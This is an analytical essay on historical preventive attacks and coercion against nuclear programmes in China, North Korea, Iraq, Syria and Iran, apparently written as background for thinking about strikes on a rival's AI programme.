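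Over the summer, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The two governments had reversed their positions since Harriman's visit to Moscow.

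American officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Richard Nixon that it was probably a curiosity and that the chance of a Soviet strike was well below half. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on another memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr (2001), who published the record of the lunch in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing American reactions to real plans, or both.

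On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about a strike on China. Gerson believes this did more than any Soviet broadcast to convince Beijing that the threat was serious. China immediately ordered preparations to evacuate cities and told their inhabitants to dig air-raid shelters, and it mobilised its border provinces the next day. It also agreed to talks, and Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear coercion, although China agreed only to negotiate and conceded nothing on the border.

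Chinese leaders still feared an attack after agreeing to talks. Kosygin told Zhou that the Soviet Union had no interest in war, but they noticed that he had not ruled out a nuclear strike. On 18 September Zhou wrote asking Moscow to confirm that neither side would attack the other, including with nuclear forces. The Soviet reply proposed a date for negotiations but did not mention the nuclear question. Moscow had made its threat believable but had offered little reassurance. A Soviet journalist with KGB connections made matters worse by writing in a London newspaper that Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear facilities.

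Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, began to suspect that the talks were a cover for a surprise attack. They compared Kosygin's visit to Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor. First they feared that his plane might carry commandos, a trick the Soviet Union had used in Czechoslovakia the year before. Then they expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. When that day passed quietly, they took the absence of an attack as a sign that one was still coming, and expected it on the eve of the negotiations, due to begin on 20 October.

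In mid-October the party advised its leaders to leave Beijing. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou. On 18 October Lin, without asking Mao first, ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and told the missile force to prepare for launch. This is the only known time China has put its nuclear weapons on full alert. The order included a missile that was not yet operational, which suggests that Lin did not fully know what weapons he had. One of Lin's aides warned that a single mistaken shot could start a world war.

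The CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles. The dangers were an accident and the possibility that the Soviet Union would detect the preparations, conclude that China was about to fire, and attack first. The Soviet delegation landed safely, and the talks began.

Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. China had threatened to answer any attack with a long ground war, and the Soviet leadership was terrified that millions of Chinese soldiers would cross the border. The archives are incomplete, so this is uncertain, but if Gerson is right, China went on nuclear alert because of a threat that Moscow did not intend to carry out. The threat also hurt the Soviet Union diplomatically. In September four senior Chinese marshals, asked to assess the situation, recommended exploiting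 the rivalry between the superpowers, and over the next few years China moved closer to the United States.

### North Korea, 1994

North Korea's nuclear programme centred on Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, where a small reactor produced plutonium. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks declared nuclear sites, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. After the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It suspended its withdrawal that June. In May 1994 it began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor, destroying much of the evidence of its past production. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five bombs.

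President Bill Clinton's administration sought sanctions at the United Nations, and North Korea declared that sanctions would mean war. William Perry, the defence secretary, had already ordered a plan to bomb Yongbyon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes him as saying later that the administration was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. South Korea had considered a raid on Yongbyon as early as 1991.

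In a 2002 newspaper article, Perry and Ashton Carter, who had worked under him at the Pentagon, wrote that they had been very confident that precision bombs could destroy the site without spreading radioactivity. But North Korea could have responded by attacking the South. Seoul, a city of more than ten million people, is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery.

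In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports two estimates of the losses a war would cause. In May 1994 military leaders told Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, dead and wounded, in the first 90 days. General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, thought a full-scale war might kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans, and do a trillion dollars' worth of economic damage. These were informed guesses, but even if they were several times too high, the war would have been a catastrophe. The CIA also believed that North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Nobody knew where it was, so a strike would have left it untouched.

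The administration pursued sanctions first. Because it took North Korea's warning seriously, it also planned to reinforce the 37,000 American troops in the South before sanctions began. On 16 June Clinton and his advisers met to choose among several options for the reinforcement. The smallest involved about 2,000 support troops, another about 10,000 troops with extra aircraft, and the largest more than 50,000 troops.

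The reinforcements were meant to deter an attack, but they could also have provoked one. North Korean officers had watched the United States spend five months assembling an army in Saudi Arabia before attacking Iraq in 1991. According to Oberdorfer, one of them told an American officer that his country would not allow such a build-up. If North Korea believed an invasion was coming, its best chance was to strike before the troops arrived. An evacuation of American civilians from South Korea, which officials were also discussing, would have looked like another sign of war. This was a security dilemma in which the weaker side's chances would get worse the longer it waited, as Japan's would have in 1941.

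The meeting was still going on when Jimmy Carter, the former president, telephoned from Pyongyang, where he had gone as a private citizen with Clinton's consent. Carter said that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. Carter also said he was about to announce this on television. Some officials were furious, but the administration decided to pursue the offer, adding the condition that North Korea must not refuel the reactor or separate plutonium from the rods. North Korea accepted, and the administration stopped pushing for sanctions.

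Kim died in July, but the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea would freeze its reactor and its plutonium plant, stop work on two larger reactors and eventually dismantle them all. In return it would receive two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and both sides agreed to move towards normal relations.

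People who favour firmness can argue that Kim gave way because he faced sanctions and more American troops. People who favour conciliation can reply that those steps had brought the two countries close to war, and that Kim compromised once someone offered him a dignified way to do so. Both accounts fit the events, and North Korea's records are closed. The episode does show that the American government had not settled on its own plan for ending the crisis when Carter called.

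The freeze lasted eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected a successful attack to delay China. It stopped known plutonium production, and the two larger reactors never operated. But North Korea worked secretly on enriching uranium, and the promised reactors fell years behind schedule. In late 2002 the United States confronted it about enrichment and cut off the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and restarted Yongbyon. It had tested six nuclear devices by the end of 2017.

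### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically compared cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered doing so, with pairs of states where neither happened. A state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests diverged.

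Fuhrmann's later survey, which also covers the years after 2000, lists more than a dozen occasions on which states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The earliest were Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. The survey also describes about ten serious plans from before 2000 that were not carried out. India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta three times in the 1980s, and once called off a raid at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, but did not receive a positive response.

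Every completed strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic state, although several democracies also considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that rivals trust autocratic governments less because few institutions restrain them. Hostility between the countries also matters. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because it had never fought a major war with Algeria.

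These findings help to explain which programmes a rival is tempted to attack. Whether it attacks also depends on feasibility and the likely consequences. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one crucial reactor, neither was close to having a bomb, and Israel destroyed both reactors from the air. China, however, had several important plants, and North Korea could devastate Seoul. Fuhrmann thinks the United States held back in both cases partly because of the military consequences it expected. India also worried about international condemnation.

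If governments attack mostly where they expect weak retaliation, this selection effect will make the strikes they carried out look safer than the ones they decided against. Suppose a state wants to destroy six foreign programmes. Three belong to weak countries, where each strike carries a 5 per cent chance of war, and three belong to strong countries, where the chance is 50 per cent. If the state strikes only the weak countries, there is an 86 per cent chance that no war follows (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An observer who saw three strikes and no war might conclude that such attacks are fairly safe, even though the risk would be ten times as high for a strike on a strong country.

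The record is also hard to interpret because many of the strikes took place in wars that had already begun, such as the one between Iran and Iraq, so they show little about whether a strike can start a war. Only a handful took place outside such wars, too few to estimate reliably how often strikes lead to war, even when the target is weak. The cases of restraint show what leaders feared, but those fears may have been exaggerated. China might have done little after an American raid in 1964, but Fuhrmann thinks an Indian attack on Kahuta could well have led to war with Pakistan, which had considered striking Indian nuclear installations in 1984.

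There is least evidence about attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons, the relevant comparison for a strike on the AI programme of a nuclear power. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, and Libya looked for help to strike Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in 1981. The only attempt in Fuhrmann's survey was during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed.

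## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria, 1981 and 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and another in Syria in September 2007, the kind of attack that American presidents chose not to make on China and North Korea. Neither Iraq nor Syria struck back, and people who favour preventive attacks cite these cases more than any others. But a strike that does not start a war can still fail to end a programme. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but within months of the 1981 strike Iraq began a secret effort to build a bomb, which grew far larger than the programme Israel had attacked.

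### The reactor at Osirak

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), traces Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to about 1971, when it feared that Israel already had them. A few years later Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would sell it only a 70-megawatt research reactor, which was less suited to producing plutonium. The reactor, Osirak, was at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

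Israel first asked France to cancel its sale of the Osirak reactor to Iraq and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions in southern France that damaged the reactor's core while it was waiting to be shipped, and they may also have murdered three of the project's scientists. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, none of this stopped the work.

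Iran bombed the Iraqi reactor site at Tuwaitha before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, in the second week of the Iran–Iraq War, four Iranian jets damaged laboratories and cooling pipes there but barely touched the reactor. Some evidence suggests that Iran spared it for fear of spreading radiation, though the pilots may just have hit the site on their way home from another raid. There was no international outcry, and even Iraq did not complain to the United Nations. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the damaged plant was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

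Two weeks after the Iranian raid, the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, urged his security cabinet to approve an attack. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed, but Begin prevailed. He wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

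On 7 June 1981, eight F-16s escorted by six F-15s dropped 16 bombs on Osirak, according to CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012). The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

### Why Iraq did not retaliate

Amos Yadlin flew in the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor and later headed Israeli military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, he argues that Iraq did not retaliate at the time because it had no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it, and was already fighting Iran. Since Iraq had little means of hitting back, its restraint is weak evidence of how a country that could would respond. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel in 1991, and some saw this as delayed revenge, but Yadlin thinks it would have done so anyway to break up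 the American-led coalition.

Iraq responded diplomatically in 1981. It had a strong case because it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel did not, and the reactor was subject to IAEA inspection. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, the resolution also said Iraq should receive compensation and called on Israel to open its nuclear programme to inspection. The IAEA suspended technical aid to Israel.

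The United States voted for the resolution but limited the consequences for Israel. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the Reagan administration held back a delivery of fighter jets, while Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". When the IAEA's conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, the American delegation walked out, and the United States did not fully return to the agency until February 1983.

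American analysts found Iraq's first reaction to the 1981 strike unusually moderate, because Iraq accepted a compromise text that imposed no sanctions on Israel. This earned Saddam goodwill, but he soon lost much of it by appealing for international help to get the Arabs nuclear weapons.

The strike did not cause a war with Iraq, but it may have had effects elsewhere. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* argues that the quarrel over the raid and American arms for Saudi Arabia weakened Washington's influence on Begin. Over the next year he bombed Beirut, annexed the Golan Heights and invaded Lebanon. Begin had other reasons for all three, so the raid's contribution is hard to judge.

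### How close Osirak would have brought Iraq to a bomb

Begin said that Saddam would have had three, four or five bombs within four years at most. To produce them at Osirak, Iraq would have had to put natural uranium into the reactor, where neutrons turn some of it into plutonium. The uranium could have gone into empty positions in the core or a "blanket" around it. Experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium this would have made. The last column below assumes that a bomb needs 5 kilograms, which is enough only for a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

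| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, empty core positions only | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Four years of operation would have produced enough material for six bombs according to the Israeli figure, one according to the Iraqis' own figure, and not even one according to the CIA's lower figure.

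These estimates do not account for inspections. French technicians were always at the site and filed daily reports, while IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks. Reiter calculates that making one bomb's worth of plutonium in secret would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, as well as extra fuel, which only France could supply. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), judged that Iraq would have found it very difficult to build a blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

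Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, replied that Iraq had already shut inspectors out once, in 1980, and could do so again, or could black out the cameras on the pretext of an air raid. The French presence makes this less worrying, but Iraq had agreed to it only until 1989. Reiter's case is therefore strongest for the 1980s. After that, the main safeguard would have been France's control of the fuel.

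According to *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the Osirak reactor was meant to teach Iraqi scientists how to run a larger one later, free of inspections. Iraq may not have planned to make its bomb material at Osirak. If so, Israel was right to suspect Iraq's long-term aims but wrong about how soon they would become dangerous.

### The secret programme

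Before the raid, Saddam told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, but he did little to organise the work and had even imprisoned two of his leading scientists. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed several of the Iraqis after the American invasion of 2003, calls the effort then "directionless and disorganized".

In September 1981 Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who came to run the programme. Jafar recalls Saddam telling him that Iraq could not hold off the Israelis "without something to deter them with". Braut-Hegghammer writes in a 2010 article, quoted by the New Statesman, that a secret weapons programme with its own staff and ample money began the same month. Her *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that no such programme had existed before the attack, and that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb.

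After the 1981 strike, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment. In 1982 it began work on electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter U-235 separates from the heavier U-238. The United States had used the method in the Second World War, and foreign experts did not expect anyone to go back to it. Export controls did not cover most of the equipment. To avoid suspicion, Iraq ordered huge iron magnet cores from Europe in rough form and finished them at home.

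Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jafar argued that leaving would reveal its intentions, and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, where much of the secret research took place, but they were authorised to check only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. In a 1983 assessment, the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". It expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor to make bomb material, and thought Iraq would have no such material before the 1990s without much more foreign help.

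Inspectors discovered the scale of Iraq's programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay, who were among them, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was designed for 70 separators. When the war began, eight were running and 17 more were being assembled. By then the plant had made only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. At full capacity it would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though they did not know whether it could have got all 70 separators working properly.

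Even during the 1991 Gulf War, American planners did not know what Tarmiya was. A plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and heavy bombers destroyed the site only after reconnaissance showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. Ten years earlier, by contrast, French technicians had been working at Iraq's main nuclear site every day.

The most quoted evidence that the raid backfired is a comparison of the programme's staff and spending, which Reiter reports grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The later figures are fairly solid, since Davis and Kay also estimated 7,000 scientists, along with 20,000 other workers and a total value of $5–10 billion. The earlier figures are weaker because Reiter takes the comparison from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, a defector who, according to his former co-author,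 had begun to exaggerate his experiences. The growth also took place over a decade, and the raid cannot explain all of it.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the strike had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful case for this view in 2004, arguing that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to master before 1991. Without the raid, Iraq could also have spent the money it put into enrichment on secret plutonium reactors.

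Iraq had no bomb in 1991. The raid can be the reason only if, without it, Osirak would have produced enough plutonium despite the inspectors and France's control of the fuel, and Iraq would have designed a working weapon. Reiter points out that in 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not solved several design problems, including the shaped explosives that compress the core. A plutonium bomb would have needed most of the same work. If Iraq had not had to enrich uranium, it might have put more people on these problems, but Reiter thinks its programme would also have been much smaller. He thinks Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

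The opposite claim, that the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely, also holds only if Iraq would otherwise have carried on without much purpose, or at least started its secret programme much later. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that the bombing had caused them to start it, but they had an obvious motive for blaming Israel. Davis and Kay noted that Iraq later cheated at its Soviet-built reactor too, and concluded that its real intentions for Osirak were unknown. Saddam was also at war with Iran and already wanted a bomb. Reiter accepts that strict inspections might eventually have driven him to work in secret, but thinks the attack probably brought this forward.

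Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict on the 1981 raid fits the record best. The raid closed off one slow and closely watched route to a bomb, but gave Saddam a strong reason to pursue another in secret. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) goes too far in calling the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Saddam's nuclear ambition came before the raid. *The Osirak Fallacy* (Betts, 2006) also goes too far in saying there is no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's weapons programme, since Braut-Hegghammer found that it pushed Iraq onto a harder technical route.

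The raid left Iraq with the bomb material it already had, about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent that France had delivered in 1980. The uranium remained in Iraq under IAEA supervision. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn this and other reactor fuel into a single bomb. Some inspectors thought the programme could have succeeded by mid-1991, though Reiter doubts this.

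The slower programme might have succeeded within a few years if there had been no war over Kuwait. The former inspector David Albright estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995, and could have made enough for three more each year by 1997. Air raids destroyed part of the programme in 1991, and inspectors dismantled the rest. Israel could not have counted on this when it attacked Osirak. Yadlin draws the more favourable lesson that even a short delay gives unexpected events time to intervene, but stopping Iraq took a war and then years of inspections backed by sanctions.

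### Al-Kibar

Syria built its reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, with North Korean help and without telling the IAEA. Foreign intelligence agencies noticed a large, cube-shaped building there in about 2004, but Israel obtained no strong evidence until March 2007 that the building housed a reactor for making plutonium.

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, and Bush refused. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that his intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under inspection, while keeping force in reserve. Olmert did not want to wait because the reactor was nearly ready. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

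The risk of war was much greater in 2007 than in 1981. Syria bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. According to Yadlin, its forces were also poised for war, and its leaders had gained confidence from the way Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had fought Israel the summer before.

Israel refused to comment on the attack and barred its journalists from reporting it. Three days later Syria wrote to the United Nations, protesting that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. It claimed they had caused no casualties or damage, and it did not ask the Security Council to meet. Syria then quickly demolished what was left and put up a new building on the site. It did not acknowledge that Israel had hit anything until weeks later, when it described the target as an unfinished military building. In October Israel confirmed that it had attacked Syria but did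 not name the target. American officials published their evidence of a reactor in April 2008, and Israel did not formally admit destroying one until 2018.

### How silence can contain escalation

Yadlin believes that Israel's silence gave President Bashar al-Assad "room for denial". A leader who does nothing after a public attack risks looking weak. If the attacker claims no victory and few people know what happened, holding back does less damage to his standing. Assad knew who had bombed the reactor, but the silence mattered because it affected what other people knew, especially Syrians and neighbouring governments.

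Keeping quiet about a strike works only if the target also wants to keep quiet. Assad did in 2007, because publicity would have revealed a reactor that he had hidden from the IAEA. Saddam had no such reason in 1981, since his reactor was legal and well known, and he could present himself as the victim. Israel had planned to keep quiet that time too, but Begin announced the raid, apparently because an election was weeks away.

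The attack must also be easy to hide. Al-Kibar was remote, and one short raid was enough. A longer campaign, or one that killed many people in a city, would have been impossible to deny. The attacker's allies must stay silent too. The United States knew about the reactor but told the public nothing until more than seven months after the raid, when the danger of immediate retaliation had largely passed.

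Finally, the attacked government has to believe that the attack is over. Deniability makes it easier to do nothing, but a government that expects more raids has reason to respond regardless of what the public knows. Israel destroyed its only target in Syria, so Assad could hold back without exposing the same programme to further attacks.

It is uncertain how much the silence contributed to Syria's restraint. Assad may have held back mainly because he expected to lose a war, and Yadlin, who was head of military intelligence in 2007, is not a neutral judge of the policy. But Syria was far better able to retaliate than Iraq had been, and its efforts to hide the damage suggest that secrecy mattered to it.

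Secrecy also made it harder to establish what Syria had been doing. IAEA inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at the site. The Long War Journal's *IAEA issues update on suspected Syrian nuclear site* (2010) reports that Syria would not explain the uranium or let inspectors test the debris. Israel withheld details of the operation that would have helped the agency interpret the traces.

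### The Begin Doctrine

After the Osirak raid, Begin declared that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it, and that every future prime minister would act the same way. The Begin Doctrine, as usually stated, is that Israel must stop hostile states that call for its destruction from acquiring nuclear weapons.

*Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), published by the BESA Center, another Israeli research institute, presents both strikes as successes for the doctrine and credits the first with delaying an Iraqi bomb by decades. Both succeeded as military operations, since Israel destroyed each reactor without losing an aircraft or starting a war. But the doctrine is meant to keep enemies from getting the bomb, and the strike in Iraq did not achieve this by itself. Israel did not bomb Iraq's enrichment plants in the 1980s,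 and even American intelligence did not understand what they were.

Syria fits the doctrine better than Iraq does. The Arms Control Association attributes this to Syria's inability to rebuild the North Korean-designed reactor on its own. Civil war began in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site. Yadlin argues that without the strike the group might have seized nuclear material. Avoiding that risk is a real benefit, though nobody could have predicted it in 2007.

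Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that starting again would cost too much, and may not find another supplier. A state with trained scientists and some facilities of its own may either give up or rebuild, because rebuilding is expensive but the attack has given it a reason to want a deterrent. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel can recover quickly and may speed up its programme. Syria fits the first description and Iraq roughly the second. She offers this only as a hypothesis, and at most three cases support it, including the wartime raids on Norway's heavy-water plant.

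Yadlin himself does not think the doctrine will always work. An attacker can safely bomb a reactor only before it starts up, when the evidence of a weapons programme is usually weakest and other governments are least likely to accept the attack. Enrichment plants are harder targets. Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel bombed in 2025, had learned from Osirak to spread its centrifuges across several places and put some underground.

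## Sanctions, sabotage and assassinations against Iran, 2006–2024

For almost two decades Iran's opponents tried to stop its nuclear programme without bombing it. The UN Security Council, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, while Israel, sometimes with American help, sabotaged nuclear plants and killed scientists. Iran retaliated for some of these measures and responded to others by enriching more uranium. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on its programme, and it kept to them until a year after the United States abandoned the agreement.

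The dispute began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, south of Tehran. Such plants use fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran said it wanted only fuel. It resumed enrichment in early 2006 after a pause for negotiations, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had worked secretly on a weapon but stopped in autumn 2003. After that, its opponents were mainly trying to limit how quickly it could make a bomb if it decided to.

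### Stuxnet

In 2010 computer-security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the American and Israeli governments, though neither has officially admitted making it. Its makers wanted Iranian engineers to blame faulty parts or their own mistakes for the damage. American officials also hoped Stuxnet would give sanctions and diplomacy more time to work, and persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran.

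The need for secrecy limited the damage from Stuxnet. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with fellow political scientist Kello, Jon Lindsay points out that Stuxnet made the plant less efficient but did not cause a catastrophic breakdown. He takes this as a sign that the planners worried about getting caught.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). These machines often broke, but not usually in such numbers. The Christian Science Monitor put the loss at more than a tenth of the plant's capacity, since inspectors had counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, puts it at a fifth, probably because it counts only the machines that were running.

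Estimates of the delay vary much more. Some early ones were three to five years. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in a student journal. Later assessments cited by Cato reduced this to a few months. A simple calculation supports the shorter figures. If a fifth of the running machines had been idle for a whole year, Iran would have lost about ten weeks' output, plus whatever time its engineers spent looking for the fault.

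Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose during the attack, from 80 to 120 kilograms a month. Albright's institute concluded in February 2011, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of uranium. It thought the loss of centrifuges might still matter, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of this type. About 9,000 were in place and another 1,000 had broken in normal use, which left materials for 2,000 to 5,000 more, and Stuxnet had used up 1,000 of those. But Iran had installed about 18,000 by late 2013, so either the estimate was too low or Iran had found more material.

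Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence that Stuxnet had any serious effect is circumstantial and inconclusive. She accepts that the programme might have grown faster without it, but sees no setback in that period. She also argues that Iran gained from the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports her view that Iran learned to protect its plants better, and that foreigners left the programme to progress quietly because they wrongly believed it had suffered a major setback. The first benefit is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the sanctions that the United States and Europe imposed in the two years after Stuxnet's discovery, which were their harshest.

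Jon Lindsay argued in a 2013 article on Stuxnet that cyber weapons add only a little to the power of states that are already strong, and that they are most attractive when deterrence is working. Iran could have answered an air raid by attacking American bases or shipping in the Gulf, which gave the United States a reason to choose a covert method instead. On this view, the United States chose Stuxnet out of caution, and its small effect was one drawback of that choice.

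Cato suggests that the attack spurred Iran to produce more. The timing makes this doubtful, because Iran could not have reacted to sabotage it had not noticed. The same problem applies to Iran's decision in February 2010 to enrich some uranium to nearly 20 per cent, which came just after the centrifuges failed but months before anyone identified Stuxnet. Iran said it needed the material to fuel a research reactor, and talks on getting that fuel from abroad had recently stalled.

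### The first killings and the attacks of 2012

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, three with bombs and one with a gun. Iran blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. The killings had no obvious effect on enrichment, which continued to expand. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist who survived a bomb in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation within months.

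In January 2012 a motorcyclist in Tehran killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz, by attaching a magnetic bomb to his car. Iran's most direct reply seems to have come the next month. A motorcyclist in New Delhi bombed an Israeli embassy car in the same way, wounding a diplomat's wife. That day police in Tbilisi defused a bomb under another Israeli embassy car, and a day later a group of Iranians in Bangkok accidentally blew up the house where they kept their explosives. Iran denied involvement, but the copied method suggests revenge. The attacks killed nobody, and Israel did not escalate.

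In August 2012 an attack on Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, wiped the data from about 30,000 of its computers. Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, called it probably the most destructive attack the private sector had yet seen. From September hackers also flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, so customers could not reach them. The Cato Institute treats both attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet.

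American officials attributed both the Aramco attack and the bank attacks to Iran, and the United States indicted seven Iranians for the bank attacks in 2016. The motive is less certain. The hackers who claimed the Aramco attack cited Saudi policy in Syria and Bahrain, and those who claimed the bank attacks cited an American film that insulted Islam, though these may have been cover stories. By the summer of 2012 Iran had more recent grievances than Stuxnet. In April a data-wiping attack similar to the one on Aramco had hit Iran's oil industry, and in July the European Union had stopped buying Iranian oil. The United States was also adding sanctions at the time, according to the Washington Institute.

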